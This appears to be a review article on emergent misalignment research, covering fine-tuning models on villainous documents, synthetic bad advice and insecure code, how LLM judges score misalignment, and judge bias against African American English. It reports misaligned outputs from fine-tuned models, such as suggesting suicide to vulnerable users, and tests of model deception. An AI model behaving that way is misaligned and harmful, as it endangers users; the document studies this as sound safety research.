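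Chat models learn from pairs of requests and answers, so a language model also wrote a request to fit each document. In one version of the data, GPT-4o-mini removed leftovers such as navigation links but kept the writer's content and tone. In another, it wrote a new question and answer, using the document only as a starting point. As a control, the researchers repeated both procedures with random documents.

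The table shows the results for two models trained on 1,000 examples at the highest learning rate. The last column is the misalignment rate divided by the share of answers that were coherent.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned | Incoherent | Misaligned share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human documents, villainous | Gemma 2 | 2.29% | 73.33% | 8.6% |
| Human documents, villainous | Gemma 3 | 4.58% | 32.08% | 6.7% |
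| Human documents, random | Gemma 2 | 3.75% | 66.25% | 11.1% |
| Human documents, random | Gemma 3 | 1.67% | 37.08% | 2.7% |
| Synthetic pairs, villainous | Gemma 2 | 6.25% | 16.25% | 7.5% |
| Synthetic pairs, villainous | Gemma 3 | 10.42% | 9.58% | 11.5% |
| Synthetic pairs, random | Gemma 2 | 3.75% | 9.17% | 4.1% |
| Synthetic pairs, random | Gemma 3 | 3.96% | 8.75% | 4.3% |

The villainous human documents never produced a misalignment rate above 4.58%, and they made many answers incoherent. They also did not consistently cause more misalignment than random documents, which caused more in Gemma 2 and in the third model, Llama 3.1.

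In the synthetic pairs, the content did matter. Across the four comparisons that Vetter and colleagues could make, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with villainous documents as with random ones. They caution that their statistical test overstates the certainty because it treats 30 answers to the same question from one trained model as independent. Pairs made from the documents chosen for Gemma 3 also worked on Gemma 2, which gave misaligned answers 10.83% of the time, its highest rate on synthetic pairs.

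The last column makes the gap between human and synthetic data look less clear. Only coherent answers can count as misaligned, so a model that mostly produces nonsense can't have a high misalignment rate. Among Gemma 2's coherent answers, a slightly larger share were misaligned after training on the villainous human documents than after training on the synthetic pairs. This doesn't show that the documents gave the model a malicious character, since barely coherent answers may look harmful for other reasons. At the lowest learning rate, with 500 human documents, both Gemma models stayed mostly coherent and gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. But 1,000 synthetic pairs produced only 2.08% misaligned answers at that learning rate. The human documents weren't tested at the intermediate learning rate, where the synthetic pairs produced about 7%.

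When Vetter and colleagues trained models on the raw documents, the chosen persona feature became stronger in 21 of 23 cases, yet the models often wrote text resembling web pages instead of answering the question. Strengthening the feature was therefore not enough to make a model misbehave coherently, which complicates the view that fine-tuning brings out an existing character. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have to tie the character to the assistant's role, which synthetic questions and answers do efficiently.

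### Faulty code, mathematics and answers

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had already tested human-written data on GPT-4o in 2025. They used functions with security holes from public code, wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and flawed items from a broad set of questions and answers. Items in the last set could be flawed without giving bad advice. For example, some answers referred to a graph the model couldn't see, and some items broke OpenAI's content rules. For comparison, they also trained models on secure functions, correct solutions and sound answers.

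Some of the resulting models had moderate to high misalignment scores, but they also became incoherent at the same time, after only five to ten training steps. When the researchers excluded models with more than 5% incoherent answers, or 15% under a looser definition of incoherence, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. Faulty human data produced only slightly more misalignment than sound data, and not consistently. The toxic persona feature, which is strongly active in models trained on synthetic bad advice, showed little activity in these models.

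The answers that the grader called misaligned were also milder. One model, trained on harmless Python functions, gave misaligned answers 2% of the time and incoherent ones 8% of the time. Asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, it suggested a polite request, then a sign, and then urinating on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance". Wang and colleagues suspect that such training makes models produce garbled, provocative text, some of which happens to look malicious. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a similar problem. Models fine-tuned on tests with one-letter or one-word answers replied to safety questions with single characters, and a safety classifier marked many of these replies unsafe.

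Because incoherence appeared so early, excluding incoherent models may have left only those with too little training to learn a new character. The persona feature's low activation is better evidence, since in the synthetic experiments its activation rose before any misbehaviour was visible.

The results were different for a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It scored 7% for misalignment before fine-tuning, for behaviour such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Fine-tuning on human data, even harmless data, could raise the score to as much as three times that level without making the model incoherent. Most of the additional bad answers were of the kinds it had given before. Human data can therefore worsen a model's existing faults without causing the broad change that synthetic bad advice does.

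Neither OpenAI nor Vetter and colleagues trained models on labelled toxic comments. Wang and colleagues say human data might still cause emergent misalignment if the data were more clearly malicious or the model had not had reinforcement learning.

### Tests on forum posts

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that training on human-written text made a model broadly misaligned. They took chemistry questions from a question-and-answer site and made two datasets, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and one with the most downvoted. Both datasets had this effect, but it was stronger with the downvoted answers.

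In this experiment, readers' votes take the place of annotators' labels. Because the questions were the same, the difference suggests that the model learned something from the answers readers rejected. But people downvote answers for being wrong or unhelpful as well as dangerous. The upvoted answers also caused misalignment, so bad content can't be the only cause. The score for alignment with human values, one of the study's two main scores, also falls when an answer is incoherent, which makes the result harder to compare with OpenAI's.

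In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine authors directly. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on about 232,000 posts from Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents write the posts, and another copy on the same number of posts from Reddit, whose users are mostly human. Before this training, the model chose the true answer to 37% of questions in a test of common misconceptions. This fell to between 19% and 23% after training on Moltbook and to about 21% after training on Reddit. At the medium training strength, the average alignment score fell from 93 out of 100 to 80 with Moltbook and 75 with Reddit, but the margins of error were around 15 points.

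Posts written by people and posts written by models had similar effects in this comparison. That counts against the idea that model-written text is harmful in itself. The comparison doesn't show whether abusive posts by people and by models would have equal effects, because the researchers didn't select either set for harm.

*Model Alignment Search* (2025) compares the internal representations of copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on either toxic or non-toxic examples. The labelled training text included public comments from a Jigsaw dataset. The "toxic" examples also included attempts to get round a chatbot's rules and the less preferred of two chatbot answers. Such pairs of models could provide the missing test if researchers asked them the usual questions about unrelated subjects. The model trained on non-toxic comments would show how much misbehaviour comes from learning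 to write like a commenter.

### Format, phrasing and unfamiliar style

The gap may exist because synthetic data look more like the test, since both consist of a user's question and an assistant's answer. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of training data but kept the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into a Python function that returned the same advice. These changes lowered misalignment by 52.5% on average. They conclude that advice has a stronger effect than code because it is closer to the test questions.

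Li and colleagues also used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each test question was from the training data. After training, models tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to that data (the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73). Models that were only instructed to play an evil character did not show this pattern, which Li and colleagues take as evidence against the persona explanation.

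In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful answers in medicine, finance or sport, with the model acting as an adviser, tutor, critic or summariser. Misalignment spread more strongly to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks within the same subject. An organism trained on toxic comments might therefore be abusive when asked to comment on a news story but fairly normal when asked for advice, and the usual misalignment questions could miss most of what it had learned.

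Format can't be the whole explanation, however, because OpenAI's human mathematics data already consisted of questions and answers, and Vetter and colleagues had paired every reformatted document with a request. Adding a request doesn't turn a story into advice, whereas rewriting the story as an answer can. For example, a document might describe a man who manipulates his partner, while a synthetic answer made from it tells the user how to manipulate theirs. Rewriting a document as a new answer can therefore change its purpose as well as its wording, and the experiment didn't separate these effects.

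Another explanation is that human text is too unlike what the model would write. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient that raises the next word's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. A word with a probability of 1% therefore gets about ten times the gradient of a word with a probability of 90%. Text full of surprising words changes the model more, and some of the change may damage its ability to answer coherently.

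The best evidence on this question comes from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI. They had GPT-4o make minimal changes, many of which were hard to notice at a glance, to the answers in four human datasets. Models trained on the rewritten answers were less incoherent and less misaligned, which suggests that unfamiliar style caused much of the apparent misbehaviour. The result doesn't explain why synthetic bad advice produces coherent malice, since making human text more familiar reduced misalignment instead of increasing it.

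Changing only the tone of the training data may have little effect. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) trained model organisms on politically slanted answers about economics, written either in academic prose or in the tone of an AI assistant. They asked models each of 175 questions 20 times and had an LLM judge look for contradictions. Organisms trained on the two versions were about equally inconsistent. Adding harmless data on other subjects restored normal consistency. The test measures whether a model contradicts itself, not whether single answers make sense, so it is only indirect evidence about the incoherence in the other studies.

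Graham and colleagues also found that synthetic organisms are less stable than their misalignment rates suggest. When they asked a model trained on insecure code who it was, it gave five incompatible identities across 20 answers. Human data may therefore differ from synthetic data partly in how much they damage the model.

The evidence best supports the view that unfamiliar style causes much of the incoherence, and that harmful content has its strongest effect when an assistant appears to be offering it to a user. A builder who wanted a coherent organism from toxic comments could have the model lightly rewrite them before training. But many chat models favour standard English, so the rewriting might remove African American English (AAE) from the comments. The annotators' bias would still have determined which comments were in the dataset, but it would be harder to detect.

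### Models in the annotator's place

Synthetic data avoid the mistakes of human annotators but depend on other judgements of what counts as harmful. A researcher writes a prompt, a model interprets it, and filters remove some of the results. How common an answer is in the finished dataset is proportional to

G(answer | prompt) × [1 − F(answer)],

where G is the probability that the generating model writes the answer and F is the probability that a filter removes it.

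The datasets that James Chua and colleagues released in 2025 contain about 33,000 medical, 12,000 legal and 9,000 security examples, according to Domingues and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the advice, and filtering left only advice that counted as harmful under the instructions Claude was given but not under the standards of the safety classifiers.

Suppose the model writes 1,000 bad medical answers, of which 200 concern overdoses. A filter removes 60% of the overdose answers, because the word "overdose" triggers it, and 10% of the others. That leaves 80 overdose answers and 720 others, so the overdose share falls from 20% to 10%. A model organism trained on the remaining answers might give less dangerous advice about overdoses than its makers expected, even though every answer in the dataset is harmful.

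A biased filter can thus have the opposite effect to a biased annotator. Annotators who wrongly associate a dialect or topic with harm add harmless examples of it to the harmful set, while a filter with the same bias removes harmful examples of it from a synthetic set. Both change what the organism can learn, but the filter's errors are harder to find because the texts it removed are no longer in the data. Researchers could check for these errors by keeping the rejected answers and comparing them with the accepted ones.

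The model that generates the data also affects how strong the effect is. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write bad advice on eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, in obviously wrong and subtly wrong versions. The obvious version was often cartoonish, for example telling people never to see a doctor. All these datasets caused similar amounts of misalignment, and more than insecure code did. The researchers attribute this difference to how they generated the advice, not to anything special about code.

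Datasets of human-written text can still depend on model annotators. GPT-4o chose the 6,000 functions that OpenAI used as its human-written insecure code. Vetter and colleagues had a language model score web documents for whether they normalised harm. They guided it with examples, such as a score of 6 out of 10 for a description of a man making his partner doubt her own judgement and 2 for a survivor's account of escaping abuse.

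GPT-4o-mini then rated how well each remaining document answered its request, and the researchers kept the 1,000 best. It was told to give the lowest rating to "controversial" answers and to those based on personal experience. This may have removed some of the most hostile documents, which could partly explain why the human text had so little effect. The synthetic pairs came from the same selection, so the rating step can't explain why they had more effect than the human text.

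## Whether the graders share the annotators' bias

Independently grading an organism's answers could reveal that its training labels were wrong, unless the grader objects to the same surface features as the annotators did. In that case, an organism that has learned only those features will get a high score for harm, and its builders may take the score as proof that the labels were good.

Suppose an organism gives 100 answers, of which 10 are harmful, 30 are rude but harmless, and 60 are fine. An LLM judge flags all the harmful answers but also half of the rude ones. The measured misalignment rate is 25%, although 15 of the 25 flagged answers are harmless. The table adds two other organisms, graded by the same judge.

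| Organism | Harmful answers | Merely rude answers | Flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original labels | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Trained on corrected labels | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Learned only to be rude | 0 | 40 | 20 |

The organisms in the top two rows both gave ten harmful answers, but a reader comparing their scores would conclude that correcting the labels removed most of the misbehaviour. The organism that is only rude scores twice as high as the one trained on corrected labels.

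### The usual grading method

Most studies of emergent misalignment use the method of Betley and colleagues, in which an LLM judge scores answers to eight open questions. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

*Position* reprints the judge's instructions. In the alignment prompt, the researcher first expresses worry that the model might be harmful, then asks how well the answer fits "human values". The judge can label an answer as code or a clear refusal instead of scoring it, but if unsure it must give a numerical score, so that no harmful case is missed. The prompt doesn't define harm or mention swearing, rudeness or dialect, so the judge must apply its own standard. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the worried opening also makes biased scores more likely.

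Researchers can use the number that the judge writes, or they can average over the numbers it might have written:

score = Σ k × p(k) / Σ p(k),

where p(k) is the probability that the judge gives to the number k.

Gupta and colleagues rescored identical answers with different judges and cutoffs. For the model trained on unpopular aesthetic tastes, the misalignment rate was 3.7% when GPT-4o mini was the judge and only scores below 30 counted as misaligned. Switching the judge to GPT-5 mini raised the rate to 8.0%, and also counting scores of exactly 30 raised it to 12.9%. The cutoff matters because many answers score exactly 30. For a model trained on bad legal advice, including those answers raised the rate from 26.9% to 42.0%. Averaging over the scores the judge could have given produced a rate of 32.7% under either cutoff.

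*Position* therefore recommends using misalignment rates only to compare models, not as absolute measures of safety. Even a comparison is valid only if the judge makes similar mistakes on both models. In the table above it doesn't, because only one of the two organisms is rude.

### Agreement between judges and people

Vetter and colleagues acknowledge the criticism but defend the method with results from Nikita Afonin and others, who used the same questions and judge in 2026. Afonin's group compared the judge's ratings with those of two people and found kappas of 0.68 and 0.75. On the simpler question of whether an answer was aligned or misaligned, the judge agreed with the two people 91% and 93% of the time.

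Claude Opus 4.8, a newer judge, did better in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that misbehave because of harmful examples in their prompts. The judge and human graders scored the same 320 answers, with a kappa of 0.87. The judge caught 85% of the answers that people considered misaligned and wrongly flagged about 1% of the others. Another rater checked 80 further answers, some deliberately chosen close to the threshold. This rater confirmed all 14 that the judge had flagged and found 20 more that it had missed, so on these models the judge erred mainly by being too lenient.

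Researchers can correct a rate for such errors if they know the judge's precision (the share of flagged answers that are really harmful) and its sensitivity (the share of harmful answers that it flags):

true rate = measured rate × precision / sensitivity.

The judge in that study had a precision of 93% and a sensitivity of 85%, which makes the true rate about 1.09 times the measured one. In the opening example, precision is only 40% and sensitivity is 100%, so a measured rate of 25% means a true rate of 10%. Applying the study's figures to that example would instead raise the estimate to 27%. Researchers therefore need to check the judge on answers from the organism they are studying.

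Even that check can fail, because kappa can be 1 when the human graders and the judge wrongly object to the same rude answers. Mistakes on a small group of answers also hardly affect overall agreement. If 12 of 240 answers are in African American English (AAE) and the judge gets all 12 wrong, it can still agree on 95% of the 240 answers with people who read those 12 correctly.

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, found that models and people shared a bias, though they studied emotion rather than harm. Three African American speakers of AAE and nine non-speakers labelled the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many AAE features, the researchers treated only the speakers' labels as correct. The models' predictions and the non-speakers' labels were both more strongly linked than the speakers' labels to dialect features that involve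 profanity, such as "his ass" used to mean "him". SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets in general American English and 60% of those in AAE. Checking these models against the non-speakers' labels alone could have made them look more accurate than they were. However, three speakers are too few to represent everyone who uses the dialect.

A test can also be faulty despite high human agreement. DeceptionBench, a test of whether models deceive, had a reported human agreement of 97.1%. Gupta and colleagues read its 150 scenarios and found 27 in which at least one version of the prompt omitted the information the model was supposed to hide. One such prompt asked the model to present a donation certificate to tax inspectors but left out the fact that the donation had never happened.

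### Tests on African American English

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested whether 19 models would label short messages as toxic or angry. The 20 messages expressed confrontation or frustration, and each was written in both standard English and AAE with the same content. Eighteen models labeled the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 labeled the AAE versions angry more often, by an average of 15 points. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which researchers often use to grade organisms.

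Twenty pairs is a small sample, and the gap for anger was statistically significant in only nine of the models. The AAE versions were also made by applying a list of grammatical features, so they may not resemble anything an AAE speaker would write. But the pattern held across models from nine organisations, so replacing one judge with another is unlikely to solve the problem.

Törnberg also found that a judge can pass one test of racial bias and fail another. The models rated people with names common among Black Americans as slightly more employable than people with typically white names. When the writers differed in dialect instead, the models rated the AAE writer employable 31 percentage points less often. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias easiest to notice.

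Safety classifiers don't all err in the same direction. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators, using GPT-5.4 to translate 4,616 prompts from standard American English into AAE and four other dialects. NSFW-T, an open classifier, flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English and 32.4% of the same prompts in AAE. It also caught 16 percentage points more of the harmful prompts in AAE, so it flagged AAE more often whether or not the prompt was harmful. OpenAI's moderation service made the opposite error, catching 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English but 26.9% in AAE.

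Kim and colleagues checked whether the filters were reacting to unfamiliar spelling in general. They added random typos to the standard prompts until these differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by a language-and-image model. The typos did not account for the dialect effects. The study tested filters for image prompts, but a grader with a similar bias could either overstate an organism's abuse in AAE or miss some of it.

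Grader bias could also distort the results of an experiment that resembles a dialect test of model organisms. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) compares how fine-tuned models respond to AAE and to equivalent standard English. The graders were Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, and GPT-4o, which rated social bias from 1 to 5. If these graders are biased against AAE, a model that answered AAE prompts partly in AAE could score higher without its answers being more hostile.

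### How far instructions change a judge

An obvious remedy is to tell the judge that rudeness isn't harm. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested how well such instructions work. They had nine models label texts from five toxicity datasets, including the 2017 keyword dataset. The models labelled each text first with only the name of the task, then with the dataset's definition, a few examples or both. The added information corrected only 34.8% of the original errors overall, and 35.7% for GPT-4o mini. Models corrected only about a fifth of the errors they had made with a stated confidence above 90%.

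The models seem to apply their own definitions of toxicity when they label text. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain in its own words what makes a text toxic, then measured how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. On a given dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the dataset's definition tended to label more accurately (correlation 0.41).

Instructions did change how many texts the models flagged. Under two narrow definitions of hate speech borrowed from other datasets, the share of texts they flagged was 7 and 12 percentage points too low. Under a broad definition from online gaming, it was 13 points too high. The models' stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so it couldn't be used to detect a wrong definition. A judge told to ignore swearing would probably flag fewer harmless answers but still make some confident mistakes, as the judge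 in the profanity experiment did.

The researchers count any departure from the dataset's label as an error, but some of those labels are biased. A model that correctly treats a friendly AAE tweet as harmless is counted as wrong if the annotators labeled the tweet offensive. The researchers repeated the analysis on a dataset designed to reduce bias against identity groups, and every model still corrected fewer than half of its errors.

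The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026) argues that moderation systems both flag harmless speech and miss real harm because they react to wording instead of to what a message does. Sabadin et al. tested five open systems in eleven languages. Some test sentences were harmless but looked like hate, for example because they quoted a hateful remark to condemn it or used a reclaimed slur. Others were hateful but contained no slurs or swearing. The table gives the results for English.

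| System | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Hate without slurs or swearing missed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% |

PolyGuard had a low miss rate but also flagged most of the harmless look-alikes, so a low miss rate is not enough on its own. The last three systems are built to judge requests to chatbots, so hate speech is not their usual task. The experiment didn't test AAE separately. Two of the three authors work for a company that builds safety systems.

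Sabadin and colleagues also describe a 2021 test in which four classifiers recognised only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs as harmless, but classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. A grader may therefore accept swearing from an organism but wrongly flag in-group uses of slurs that the organism picked up from its training tweets.

### The end of Perspective

Perspective API, the toxicity-scoring tool used for many of the results on detoxified models, is still running in early December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on 31 December, and the company won't help users move to another tool.

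Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They describe how Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers, so scores from different years aren't comparable. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat such checks or score a new organism to compare it with an old result. To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

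Older results remain usable if readers remember what the tool measured. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity includes rude and disrespectful comments, so a high score for a rude organism is correct by that definition, but misleading when a researcher reports it as evidence of malice. The tool also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so it could score a long answer on its opening swear words or miss a threat at the end.

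Hartmann and colleagues are most concerned about circular use, in which researchers use Perspective to label or filter training data and then to grade the resulting models. A model that had learned the tool's mistakes would score well because the grader makes the same mistakes. Human ratings offer some protection. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective for both filtering and grading, but they also had people rate the texts, and these raters often disagreed with high automatic toxicity scores for strongly detoxified models.

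Replacing Perspective with Detoxify would leave much of the problem in place, because Detoxify was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without renaming it. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions.

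### Checks that separate harm from style

Before grading an organism, researchers can give the judge the same content in two dialects and average the difference:

dialect effect = mean of [score(AAE version) − score(standard version)].

An AAE speaker should confirm that each pair means the same thing. Small tests can mislead because chance alone produces a gap. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, two groups with the same true error rate of 10% differed by an average of 3.4 percentage points with 100 cases each, and by 1.2 points with 800. Matched pairs should reduce this noise.

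Researchers could run a similar check on the organism's own answers by rewriting each flagged answer politely in standard English and grading it again. In the opening example, the 15 rude answers should pass and the 10 harmful ones should still fail, which would lower the rate from 25% to 10%. Someone has to compare each rewrite with the original, because a rewrite that turns a threat into a complaint would remove the harm along with the style.

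Judges of different origin are useful mainly where they disagree, because people can then read the disputed answers. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B flagged a person's statement that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing, while Gemma 2 9B did not. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares four filters for training data with three safety classifiers. Even the filter that agreed best with the classifiers reached kappas of only 0.25 to 0.50. Agreement between judges is less reassuring, since 18 of Törnberg's 19 models leaned the same way on AAE.

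When an answer is in AAE or uses its vocabulary, some of the human graders should speak the dialect. Graders shouldn't know which organism wrote an answer or how the judge scored it. Researchers should report the labels from AAE speakers separately from those of the other graders.

Finally, researchers can replace the single alignment score with separate scores for dangerous advice, threats, contempt for a group, and rudeness. The organism in the opening example would then score 10% for harm and 30% for rudeness alone. An answer's tone may still influence the judge's score for danger. To measure this, researchers can mix in answers known to be harmless that share the organism's style, such as useful advice full of swearing. Any harm the judge reports in these answers is an error. *Position* includes such controls in its checklist for misalignment research.

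Tools that read a model's internal activity need the same controls. Gupta and colleagues took two deception detectors trained by other researchers and tested them on false statements that weren't meant to fool anyone. Both classified at least 87% of sarcastic remarks as deceptive, and did the same with answers from a game in which the model was supposed to reply incorrectly.
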